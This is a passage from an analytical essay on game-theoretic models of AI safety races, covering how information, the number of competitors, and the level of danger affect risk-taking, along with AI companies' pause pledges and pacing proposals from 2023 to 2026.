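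How much reducing enmity (e) helps depends on what the teams know. For two teams at µ = 0.5, cutting e from 1 to 0.1 lowers the risk from 75% to zero with no information and from 83% to 19% with public information, but only from 83% to 70% with private information. Even a team with little enmity wants to stay ahead of weaker teams because they take fewer precautions, and to do so it has to cut its own. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss how little goodwill alone helps when information is private.

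With no information, each extra team lowers every team's chance of winning, so each has less reason to protect the value of a win. With public information, adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two. At e = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% with no information and from 67% to 83% with public information.

With private information, the effect reverses when µ is high. At e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. By the formulas, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 7.3 at e = 1, or about 3.8 at e = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues report the reversal in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. They see little practical use for it, since anyone who split up a team would have to make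 the new teams forget each other's capabilities.

**Information.** Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. They call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. The model supports half of the claim, because ignorance of all capabilities is never more dangerous in it than either kind of knowledge. Teams that don't know where they stand choose a level of safety suited to an average race, while informed teams cut safety when they find themselves weak or closely matched.

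Either private or public information can make the race safer. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, two teams face a risk of 78% with private information and 67% with public information. With public information, the second team gets half the value of the leader's success, so the leader can set its safety level at twice the capability gap between them. That gap averages 1/6, so the leader's safety averages 1/3, compared with 2/9 for the winner under private information. Private information becomes safer once µ passes about 1.7. When µ is large, a private-information race is risky only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ. A public-information race is risky whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes less likely only at a rate of 1/µ.

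Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise teams to share information when both capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which the model leaves out.

### Safety as a pure handicap

Under the score c − s, precautions can only slow a team down. In *Superintelligence 28*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability are as separate in practice as the model requires. He thinks they may reinforce each other if AI develops into systems that work closely with people over long periods. An unsafe system would then also be less useful. Customers might reward careful companies too, and many AI researchers may care about safety for its own sake. A commenter replied that such helpful incentives don't change where effort should go, because policy matters most where the incentives are bad. That reply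 supports using the model to identify which situations deserve attention, but not to estimate probabilities.

To see how much the objection matters, suppose full safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, because a safer system is also easier to use or sell. This is equivalent to doubling µ under the original rules, since doubling every team's score leaves the winner unchanged. For two teams at e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero with no information, from 67% to 33% with private information and from 67% to 42% with public information. If safety does not lower the score on balance, every team chooses full safety in all three cases. Research into safety methods that lower the score less is therefore a way to get the effect of a larger µ, which Armstrong and colleagues considered mostly fixed.

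Researchers have measured a similar trade-off in language models, which they call the alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. It also describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

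Other work suggests that part of the loss is avoidable. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces some of it to training a model to imitate whole answers that it would not have written itself, which changes its general reasoning as well as its safety decisions. Concentrating the training on the safety-critical parts of the model's own answers improved the trade-off. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic documents to a model's early training made it better aligned and only marginally affected its general capabilities. That paper also argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods with a low tax, as the race model would predict. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

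These results count against the assumption that full safety always takes one point off a team's score, but they don't show how much it really takes off. They measure how much ability a finished AI system loses, while the race model is about time. A company that delays a release for three months of testing loses time even if its system loses no ability. The experiments also concern the behaviour of current systems, and precautions against losing control of a much stronger one could require a larger sacrifice.

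### One winner, one decision, one distribution

In the model, only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. The justification, given in a footnote, is that if a careless team causes a disaster first, then that team has won. This reasoning covers a disaster that happens at the finish and ends the race, but not one caused by a second team that carries on after a safe win. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption in their own model and list it among the model's limitations. In the first example, with no information and both teams at s = 1/2, the risk would rise from 50% to 75% if the loser also completed its system and both systems had to be safe. That figure assumes the teams' choices stay fixed, but they might change, since winning safely would no longer secure the prize, and the loser might add precautions once the race was over. Danger can also arise before anyone finishes.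 In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it builds up with every month that a capable model is in use and every step in training a stronger one.

Each team also chooses its level of safety once and does not change it. This conflicts with the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues use to justify the equilibrium, because a ratchet requires teams to watch each other and revise their choices. Such teams could also punish a rival for cutting safety, as in the repeated game between two countries, or slow down near the end of the race. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a race with many moves, a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival.

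Because each team in the model makes a single choice, a team that learns its own capability learns only how likely it is to win. A real team might discover that its system is close to being dangerous and take more precautions. That would weaken the finding that it is safer for teams not to know their own progress. Later models with other assumptions change the results on information further.

The result about the number of teams depends heavily on the assumption that capability is uniformly distributed. The following calculation, which is not in the 2013 paper, uses an exponential distribution instead, in which most teams are fairly weak and a few are far stronger. The average gap between the top two teams is then the same for any number of teams, because an extra team is as likely to pull far ahead as to close in on the leader. With an average capability of 0.5, the same as in the uniform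 case at µ = 1, and with e = 1, the risk under public information is 57% for two, five or fifty teams. With no information, it is 50% for any number. Merging teams would not reduce the risk in either case, so the advice to reduce their number depends on how capability is spread among developers, which Armstrong and colleagues assumed and did not measure.

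## The safety race under other assumptions

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks once they know how capable they are, usually take more when more teams compete, and take fewer when a disaster would be worse. Later models keep the conflict between speed and safety but change who can win, how long the race lasts or who suffers in a disaster. These changes alter some of the 2013 results.

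### Does knowing more about rivals raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. Their two states have the same choices and payoffs as two teams in the 2013 model, and a state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety. But the first state now wins with probability

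exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by half a point wins 73% of the time at m = 2 and 95% of the time at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 results, in which the leader always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when developers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology builds closely on an existing one.

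Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and one lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity, so its expected gain is emsε/4. Its expected loss is ε/2, because it has an even chance of winning and would then face the extra risk. The gain equals the loss at s = 2/(em). At e = 1 and m = 6, each state keeps its safety at 1/3, whereas tied teams in the 2013 model drop every precaution. If e stays at 1 and m is 2 or below, neither state takes any risk.

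The same thing happens when neither state knows its own capability. When e = 1 and µ, the top of the capability range, is also 1, the 2013 model gives a risk of 50%. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives 35% at m = 6 and zero when m is below about 2.4.

Their main result is that whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on how decisive the race is. In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and less dangerous when m is below 6. They attribute the danger under public information to close races, where luck sharply reduces what a state can gain by cutting corners. With private information, they attribute it to weak states that don't know how close the race is, and a little luck hardly changes those states' calculations. They conclude that the 2013 warning against sharing information holds only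 for highly decisive races.

However, the private-information formula behind this comparison appears to be wrong. If the states' capabilities are almost identical, there is nothing to learn, so all three information conditions should give the same level of safety. But at e = 1 the formula gives about 1.39/m, while the no-information and public-information conditions both give 2/m. The formula therefore overstates the danger of private information. At e = 1, µ = 1 and m = 6, it gives a risk of 59%, slightly above the 57% for public information. Solving the private-information game numerically gives about 52%, which makes private information safer than public information even though luck still matters. No information is safest either way, at 35%, so that part of the 2013 result still holds. The claim that luck makes public information safer than private needs a corrected calculation before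 anyone relies on it.

The historical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give for the danger of secrecy may better illustrate the danger of false information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American estimate was wrong, whereas a state in the model always knows the true range of its rival's capability.

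They also show that, whatever the states know, each takes fewer precautions if the loser's precautions also count towards safety, for example because both states run dangerous tests along the way. Each state's own caution then does less to protect the prize it hopes to win. With no information, e = 1, µ = 1 and no luck, giving the winner's and loser's precautions equal weight lowers each state's safety from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

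### Rivals who can wait and catch up

In both of these models, a state chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait and learn. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In each period, a state may deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. A state that has not reached level 3 then has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 can deploy without danger. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e between 0 and 1.

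A simplified case shows when a state that has fallen behind will gamble. Suppose it has one attempt left before its rival wins for certain. Waiting gives it −e. An attempt causes a disaster with probability δ, fails harmlessly with probability σ and wins otherwise, so it is worth −δ − σe. The attempt is better if

e > δ/(1 − σ).

With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the laggard gambles if e exceeds 0.4. If its technology is poorer and σ is 0.75, it gambles only if e exceeds 0.8. The full model has the same pattern. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or has little chance of success, waits until it catches up before cutting corners, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. A hostile and fairly capable laggard cuts corners while it is behind. Catching up makes that race safer, because the laggard can then win without using the riskiest version.

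Both states can see everything in the model by Stafford and colleagues, so it can't show what happens when information spreads. But it weakens a common argument for openness. In the 2013 model and the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of a wide gap makes states more careful because the laggard gives up. In the Stafford model, a bitter rival may respond to the same knowledge by taking more risks.

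Information can also help players enforce restraint if the race lasts long enough for them to respond to each other. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, pacing is harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model when capabilities are hidden. In the repeated RAND game, the threat of punishment likewise fails if a country detects cheating too late. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI. But near the end, a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. Capability reports could therefore be useful for years and then become dangerous shortly before a breakthrough, which is a reason to agree in advance on what happens when a report shows that one side is close.

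### Do more firms raise the risk?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger, but for a different reason than the 2013 model. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

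The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain. With more firms than that, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let a safe win be worth 100, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −200 to every firm, whoever causes it. If the probability of disaster is p, reaching AGI first is worth

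100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p,

which is negative once p passes 1/3. If a rival gets there first, the firm's expected payoff is −200p. At p = 40%, winning is worth −20 and losing is worth −80. Every firm would rather that nobody built AGI, but each would also rather win than lose. In this example, the critical number of firms is the one at which competition pushes p past 1/3. The comparison assumes that a rival would succeed soon anyway. A firm with no rivals would simply stop.

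Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With fewer firms than the same critical number, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, but with more firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Impatience may explain this. If AGI is worth having, firms spend on speed partly to get it sooner, and that motive weakens as arrival gets closer, which frees money for safety. If AGI has negative expected value, firms spend less on speed because they want to delay it. That restraint weakens in a faster race, because there is less time to gain by delay.

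This means that a limit on computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry. In the Harris School of Public Policy article, Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But while extra resources lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives, they also make it arrive sooner. Suppose they cut the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, from 20% to 18%, but raise the chance that it arrives within five years from 50% to 60%. The risk over those five years then rises from 10% to 10.8%. Whether the extra resources are still an improvement depends on how the additional years before a later arrival would have been used.

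Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down as well. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. Both remedies work because each firm's best speed depends on how fast it expects the others to go.

Competition can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments instead of running its own, in which case too few firms deploy. But a first-mover advantage may lead firms to deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. The models in which more firms raise the risk mostly leave out learning from rivals. Such learning matters most when early failures are small enough for rivals to survive and study them, and least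 when the first failure is a global disaster.

### Does greater danger restrain the players?

Tan takes the logic of racing at a loss further and concludes that even an enormous disaster would not slow the race. Two players can each deploy AGI worth V at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player D. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their payoffs are:

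- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. When a player compares leading with following, the loss cancels out, and leading is better once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Unlike this threshold, the value at which the leader expects to gain from deploying, [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π], depends on D. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region", in which a player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so.

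If I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5, whatever the cost of disaster, D. When D is 100, the leader expects a loss unless AGI is worth at least 37.5. When D is 200, AGI must be worth at least 62.5. Doubling D therefore doubles the range of AGI values at which the leader deploys at an expected loss, from 25 to 50, because the upper limit rises while the lower one stays at 12.5. (The paper's formula subtracts the upper limit from the lower one, which would make the gap appear to shrink.) In this model, a worse disaster makes the race more harmful but doesn't speed it up, because the players behave exactly as before.

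The result depends on the alternative to deploying. In Tan's model, a player that doesn't lead must follow, because its rival will deploy anyway. He says this distinguishes his model from the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, in which a country decides whether to start racing. Suppose instead that both players can hold back, and that lasting restraint is worth 0 to each. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With V = 30 and the other numbers unchanged, Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

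| Outcome | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 deploys alone | −6 | −26 |
| Both try to deploy | −13 | −33 |
| Player 2 deploys alone | −20 | −40 |

This is a stag hunt. At D = 100, a player should hold back if it is more than 54% confident that its rival will. At D = 200, the threshold falls to 21%. With these payoffs, danger is a strong reason for restraint if the rival might hold back, but it is irrelevant if the rival is certain to deploy. Tan's result describes the equilibrium of this game in which both players race, which exists however large D is. The RAND model also has such an equilibrium.

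The cancellation also depends on both players being equally safe. In Tan's analysis, a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to lead, equal to D times the difference in safety. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25 at D = 100 and to zero at D = 200. The more such a player fears a disaster, the sooner it deploys. Tan cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. If both players believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, and their shared fear of disaster speeds up the race.

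Danger becomes a restraint again if a player expects its rival's deployment to be safer than its own. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but he gives the leader and the follower the same π. If the rival would deploy later and so reach 85% safety, a player that deployed now at 80% would add to the risk. The threshold then rises to 18.75 at D = 100 and to 25 at D = 200. The effect of danger on the race therefore depends on whether a player thinks its own deployment would be safer or more dangerous than its rival's.

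In most of the other models, greater danger leads to more caution. When a disaster would do more harm, states move towards pausing in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and towards more safety in the 2013 model and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing forever is not an equilibrium if the risk of disaster is high.

Stafford and colleagues show that a more dangerous technology can lower the total risk. In their example with e = 0.3, the states always deploy their most powerful versions if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above that, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above about 20%, one in which the leader waits too. A safety improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk by leading both states to deploy, an effect economists call risk compensation. Once the technology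 is safe enough that both states deploy it anyway, every further improvement lowers the total risk. When there are several equilibria, these figures use the safest, so they reflect how well the states could do if they coordinated.

Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of a global catastrophe, will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This follows if each player remains sure that its rival will deploy. In the stag hunt above, an accident could slow the race by changing that belief, even if the prize stayed the same. As with a shared assessment of risk in the RAND model, it would have to affect both players.

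### Sharing the prize

If players race because second place is worth so little, making it worth more should slow them down. In Tan's model, this means raising S, the follower's share. He finds that the players deploy only when it benefits them jointly if the share is

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the share is 40%. Players then wait until AGI is worth 62.5, when their combined expected gain covers the cost of disaster to both. At D = 200, the share rises to 44%. An even split removes the motive to lead for a larger share, because the leader would pay for development and gain nothing over the follower. But at D = 200, a player that thinks its system is five percentage points safer than its rival's would still want to lead, because of the other motive described above.

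Tan's alternative is a financial penalty for unsafe deployment. By his formula, the leader would have to post a bond of 2D, twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, which he admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. But under that formula, the leader loses the bond only if a disaster happens, while in the text he describes a bond that the leader forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that penalty is certain, the bond could be much smaller, 40 instead of 200 in the example with D = 100. The practical difficulty would then be certification, since someone would have to judge reliably whether an unprecedented system was safe.

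The 2021 model of a windfall clause by Bova and colleagues gives the shared prize to good causes instead of to the loser. Every firm pledges a fraction τ of any enormous profit from AI. The model adds a number w, between 0 and 1, for how bad a firm considers it that the money goes to these causes. At w = 0 the firm values the donations as highly as its own profit, and at w = 1 it considers them as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies enmity by

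(1 − τ) / (1 − τw),

so a pledge of the whole prize reduces it to zero. Every firm then chooses full safety and can expect a payoff of 1 − w.

For two firms with public information, e = 0.5 and µ = 2, the risk without a clause is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. Pledging everything is better for both firms if w is below 0.42. At w = 0.2, for example, each firm's expected payoff is 0.8. The clause is more attractive in more dangerous races. At e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk without a clause is 67% and each firm's expected payoff is only 0.17, so both would gain from pledging everything even if they considered the donations 80% as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no firm can benefit from the safer race without signing.

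They also argue that firms would rarely want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead, but their own example casts doubt on this. With w = 0.2, the leader gets 0.8 under a full pledge. Without a pledge, its payoff equals its level of safety, which is twice its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore prefers no clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.4, which happens in 64% of races. A smaller pledge would reduce this temptation, but a leader that would be fully safe anyway gains nothing from any pledge. Firms can agree on the clause most easily before they know who will need to honour it, so it needs a penalty for leaving.

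Collecting the money is even harder, because a firm with an enormous windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. In Tan's model the winner dominates every rival, including militarily, which makes a promise to share even less credible. Both papers show that sharing would reduce racing if the players believed the winner would share. Giving them reason to believe this would require steps before the race ends, such as shared ownership of the project or control over the computers it runs on.

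### The models compared

In the table, a plus sign means the change raises risk, a minus sign means it lowers risk, and a zero means it does not affect what the players do. A dash means the effect cannot be determined from the model. The information column compares known capabilities with hidden ones.

| Model | More information | More firms | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | + compared with none; public against private depends on enmity and µ | + usually; − with private information and high µ | − |
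| Emery-Xu and colleagues | + compared with none; public against private disputed | – | − |
| Stafford and colleagues | – | – | − if it stops a state deploying; + otherwise |
| Abraham and colleagues | − if it exposes cheating in time | – | − if each expects restraint; 0 if each expects racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | – | – | − |
| Fudenberg and Koh | − | – | − |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | – | + | – |
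| Choi and colleagues | – | + if firms rush; − if they wait to learn | – |
| Tan | − early in the race; + near the end | – | 0 if players are equally safe; + if each thinks itself safer |

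## AI companies' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Several of the models above have one equilibrium in which everyone races and another in which everyone holds back, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried to influence those expectations with written policies and public statements. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their own work. Whether a promise or a pause should change a rival's plans depends on whether it is conditional on the rival's actions, whether the rival can verify it, and what the company would lose by going back on it.

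### What makes a promise change a rival's choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling treated a promise as a kind of commitment. It influences another player only if that player can see it and has reason to think that breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. He also pointed out that a player has to carry out a promise that succeeds, but not a threat that succeeds. A promise to pause is therefore hardest to keep just after the rival has paused.

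In the prisoner's dilemma table above, suppose A can bind itself before B chooses. B's payoffs then depend on what A has promised.

| A's binding promise | B pauses | B races | B's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause whatever B does | 3 | 5 | Race |
| Pause if B pauses, race if B races | 3 | 1 | Pause |

If A pauses unconditionally, B's best reply is to race, which leaves A with a payoff of 0. If A instead commits to matching B's choice, B can no longer race alone, so its best reply is to pause.

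A's promise to match B's choice needs backing only for the case where B pauses. If B races, A wants to race too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. But if B pauses, A could gain 2 by racing, so B has reason to trust the promise only if A would lose more than 2 by breaking it.

A also has to know what B is doing. Let h be the probability B assigns to A keeping its promise, and let u be the probability that B could race without A noticing. B gets 3h on average by pausing and 5u + (1 − u), or 1 + 4u, by racing, so it pauses if 3h exceeds 1 + 4u. If B is certain that A will keep its promise, B pauses only if A has a more than 50% chance of catching it racing. If B is only 80% sure, that chance must be more than 65%.

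Cheap talk, meaning promises that firms can make or break without penalty, does not change the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, each firm wants to pause if the other does, so a promise needs no penalty to back it, and talk might help the firms reach the better equilibrium. But the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talk may carry no information even in such a game. A firm that plans to race gets 2 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races, so it also has a reason to promise a pause.

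Commitments can also do harm if both sides hurry to make them. In chicken, each firm gains by locking itself into racing before its rival does. If both try, there is a probability s that neither notices the other's step in time, so both have to race and get 0. Otherwise each has an even chance of being first, for an average of 3. Trying is therefore worth 3(1 − s), while giving way at once is worth 1, so both firms try as long as s is below 2/3. At s = 1/2, the risk of disaster is 12.5% under the invented rule that sets it at 5% if one firm races and 20% if both do. Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in a 2019 post. Schelling had described the same danger in bargaining, where two sides may bind themselves to incompatible demands and make a deal impossible.

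### Written pledges, 2018 to February 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2013 race model with public capabilities, the leader cuts safety only to stay ahead of the second team, so a leader that believed the second team's promise to give way could choose full safety. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to success. It could therefore stay in the race without openly breaking its promise, and no rival can be sure that the promise applies to it.

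Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and calls it the first policy of its kind. Under it, the company would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. The pledge applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency where a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe. It was therefore close to the unconditional promise in the table above, which gives a rival a reason to race. Rivals could read the policy, but Anthropic judged its own compliance and its board could amend the text. The main penalty for breaking the pledge was the anger of employees and customers who had relied on it.

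Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Of the early pledges, this is the closest in form to a matching promise, because a careless rival can no longer count on OpenAI's restraint. But it covers safeguards, not pauses, and the word "may" leaves OpenAI free to relax its requirements or keep them. The clause would deter a rival only if that rival had something to lose from a less careful OpenAI.

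After Hassabis answered at Davos in January 2026, Amodei agreed that a pause by every competitor would be better for the world but added, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Neither promised anything, so both answers were cheap talk, but Amodei's remark still suggests which game he thinks he is in. In a stag hunt, companies that could see each other pause would not need enforcement. If he thinks an agreement needs enforcing, he expects at least one rival to gain by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

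A month later Anthropic replaced its scaling policy. Semafor reported that version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm that pauses while its rival races gets the worst payoff. It also suggests that Anthropic could withdraw its 2023 pledge with little penalty, although it did so openly, so its rivals know its current policy.

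The new condition depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, unlike "I pause if you pause", which depends on whether rivals pause. If two evenly matched companies both adopted it, neither would ever pause, even though close races are among the most dangerous in several of the models above. A rival could in principle trigger Anthropic's pause by stopping long enough to fall far behind, but few companies would agree to do that.

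*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already set out a sturdier arrangement in four versions. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, the others pause related work, and nobody resumes until safety thresholds are met. In the weakest version, only public pressure holds developers to the pause. The other three rely on an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a law requiring them to test and pause. Like the weakest version, Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on public pressure, but it gave rivals no role.

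### The pacing debate, June to September 2026

In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic argued in a post for an option to slow or pause frontier development. They wanted advanced labs to be able to verify that rivals worldwide had actually stopped or slowed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They also warned that a slowdown might simply let "the least cautious actors catch up" (quoted in BizPac Review, *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*, 2026). Anthropic described a promise to slow or pause if rivals did the same, and the monitoring it would need, but didn't yet offer to make that promise.

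In July, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It had 1,171 signatures in one count. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories and noted that they wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduces the company's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

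The letter committed nobody to a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A joint public statement can create common knowledge, but this one does so only about the signatories' views, and a company's employees don't decide its strategy. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for their talk of doom.

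Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the obstacle to a slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma. It cited the fear that China would take the lead if only American labs slowed down, and the dependence of roughly 40% of the US stock market on optimism about AI. The letter's signatories described the same pressure on companies not to slow down unilaterally. That pressure exists in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the letter doesn't show which game the labs are in.

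In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He had three steps in mind:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

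Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said OpenAI would adopt them too.

A company that unconditionally offers evaluators access need not slow down, so its offer doesn't encourage rivals to race as an unconditional pause would. The offer is useful because it lowers u, the chance of racing unnoticed, on which a later matching promise would depend. Amodei says evaluators can check whether a company "is actually following" the practices it claims to follow, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These checks can reassure a rival only if the evaluators are also free to report what they find.

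Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. In the example above, a rival that is 80% sure the other will keep its word pauses if its own chance of racing unnoticed is 30%, but not if it is 40%. Partial access might therefore produce no restraint at all if it leaves that chance too high.

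Elon Musk, who also endorsed pacing, expected research to continue but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Rivals can easily check this restraint because model releases are public. But it doesn't address dangers that arise inside a company, such as an AI system that speeds up the development of its successor, and rivals still have to guess about unreleased models.

In September, OpenAI actually paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, without making the pause conditional on rivals doing the same. Outsiders learned of the pause from OpenAI's announcement and had little means of checking how complete it was. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as an argument for common standards.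 Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises their reasoning that shared rules would let a developer be cautious without falling behind rivals.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke it would lose standing with the White House and the public but face no fixed penalty, unlike a company that broke a law requiring audits. The accord provides for oversight, not a pause, so it could at most make later promises easier to check.

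Governments showed less interest in slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto writes that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants cooperation with China and continued export controls on advanced chips. China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers. These demands conflict, but neither side has irrevocably committed to them, so the two countries are not yet in a commitment race. If Congress wrote the export controls into law and China publicly made their removal a condition of any agreement, both would find it harder to compromise.

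### Delays and waiting periods, October to December 2026

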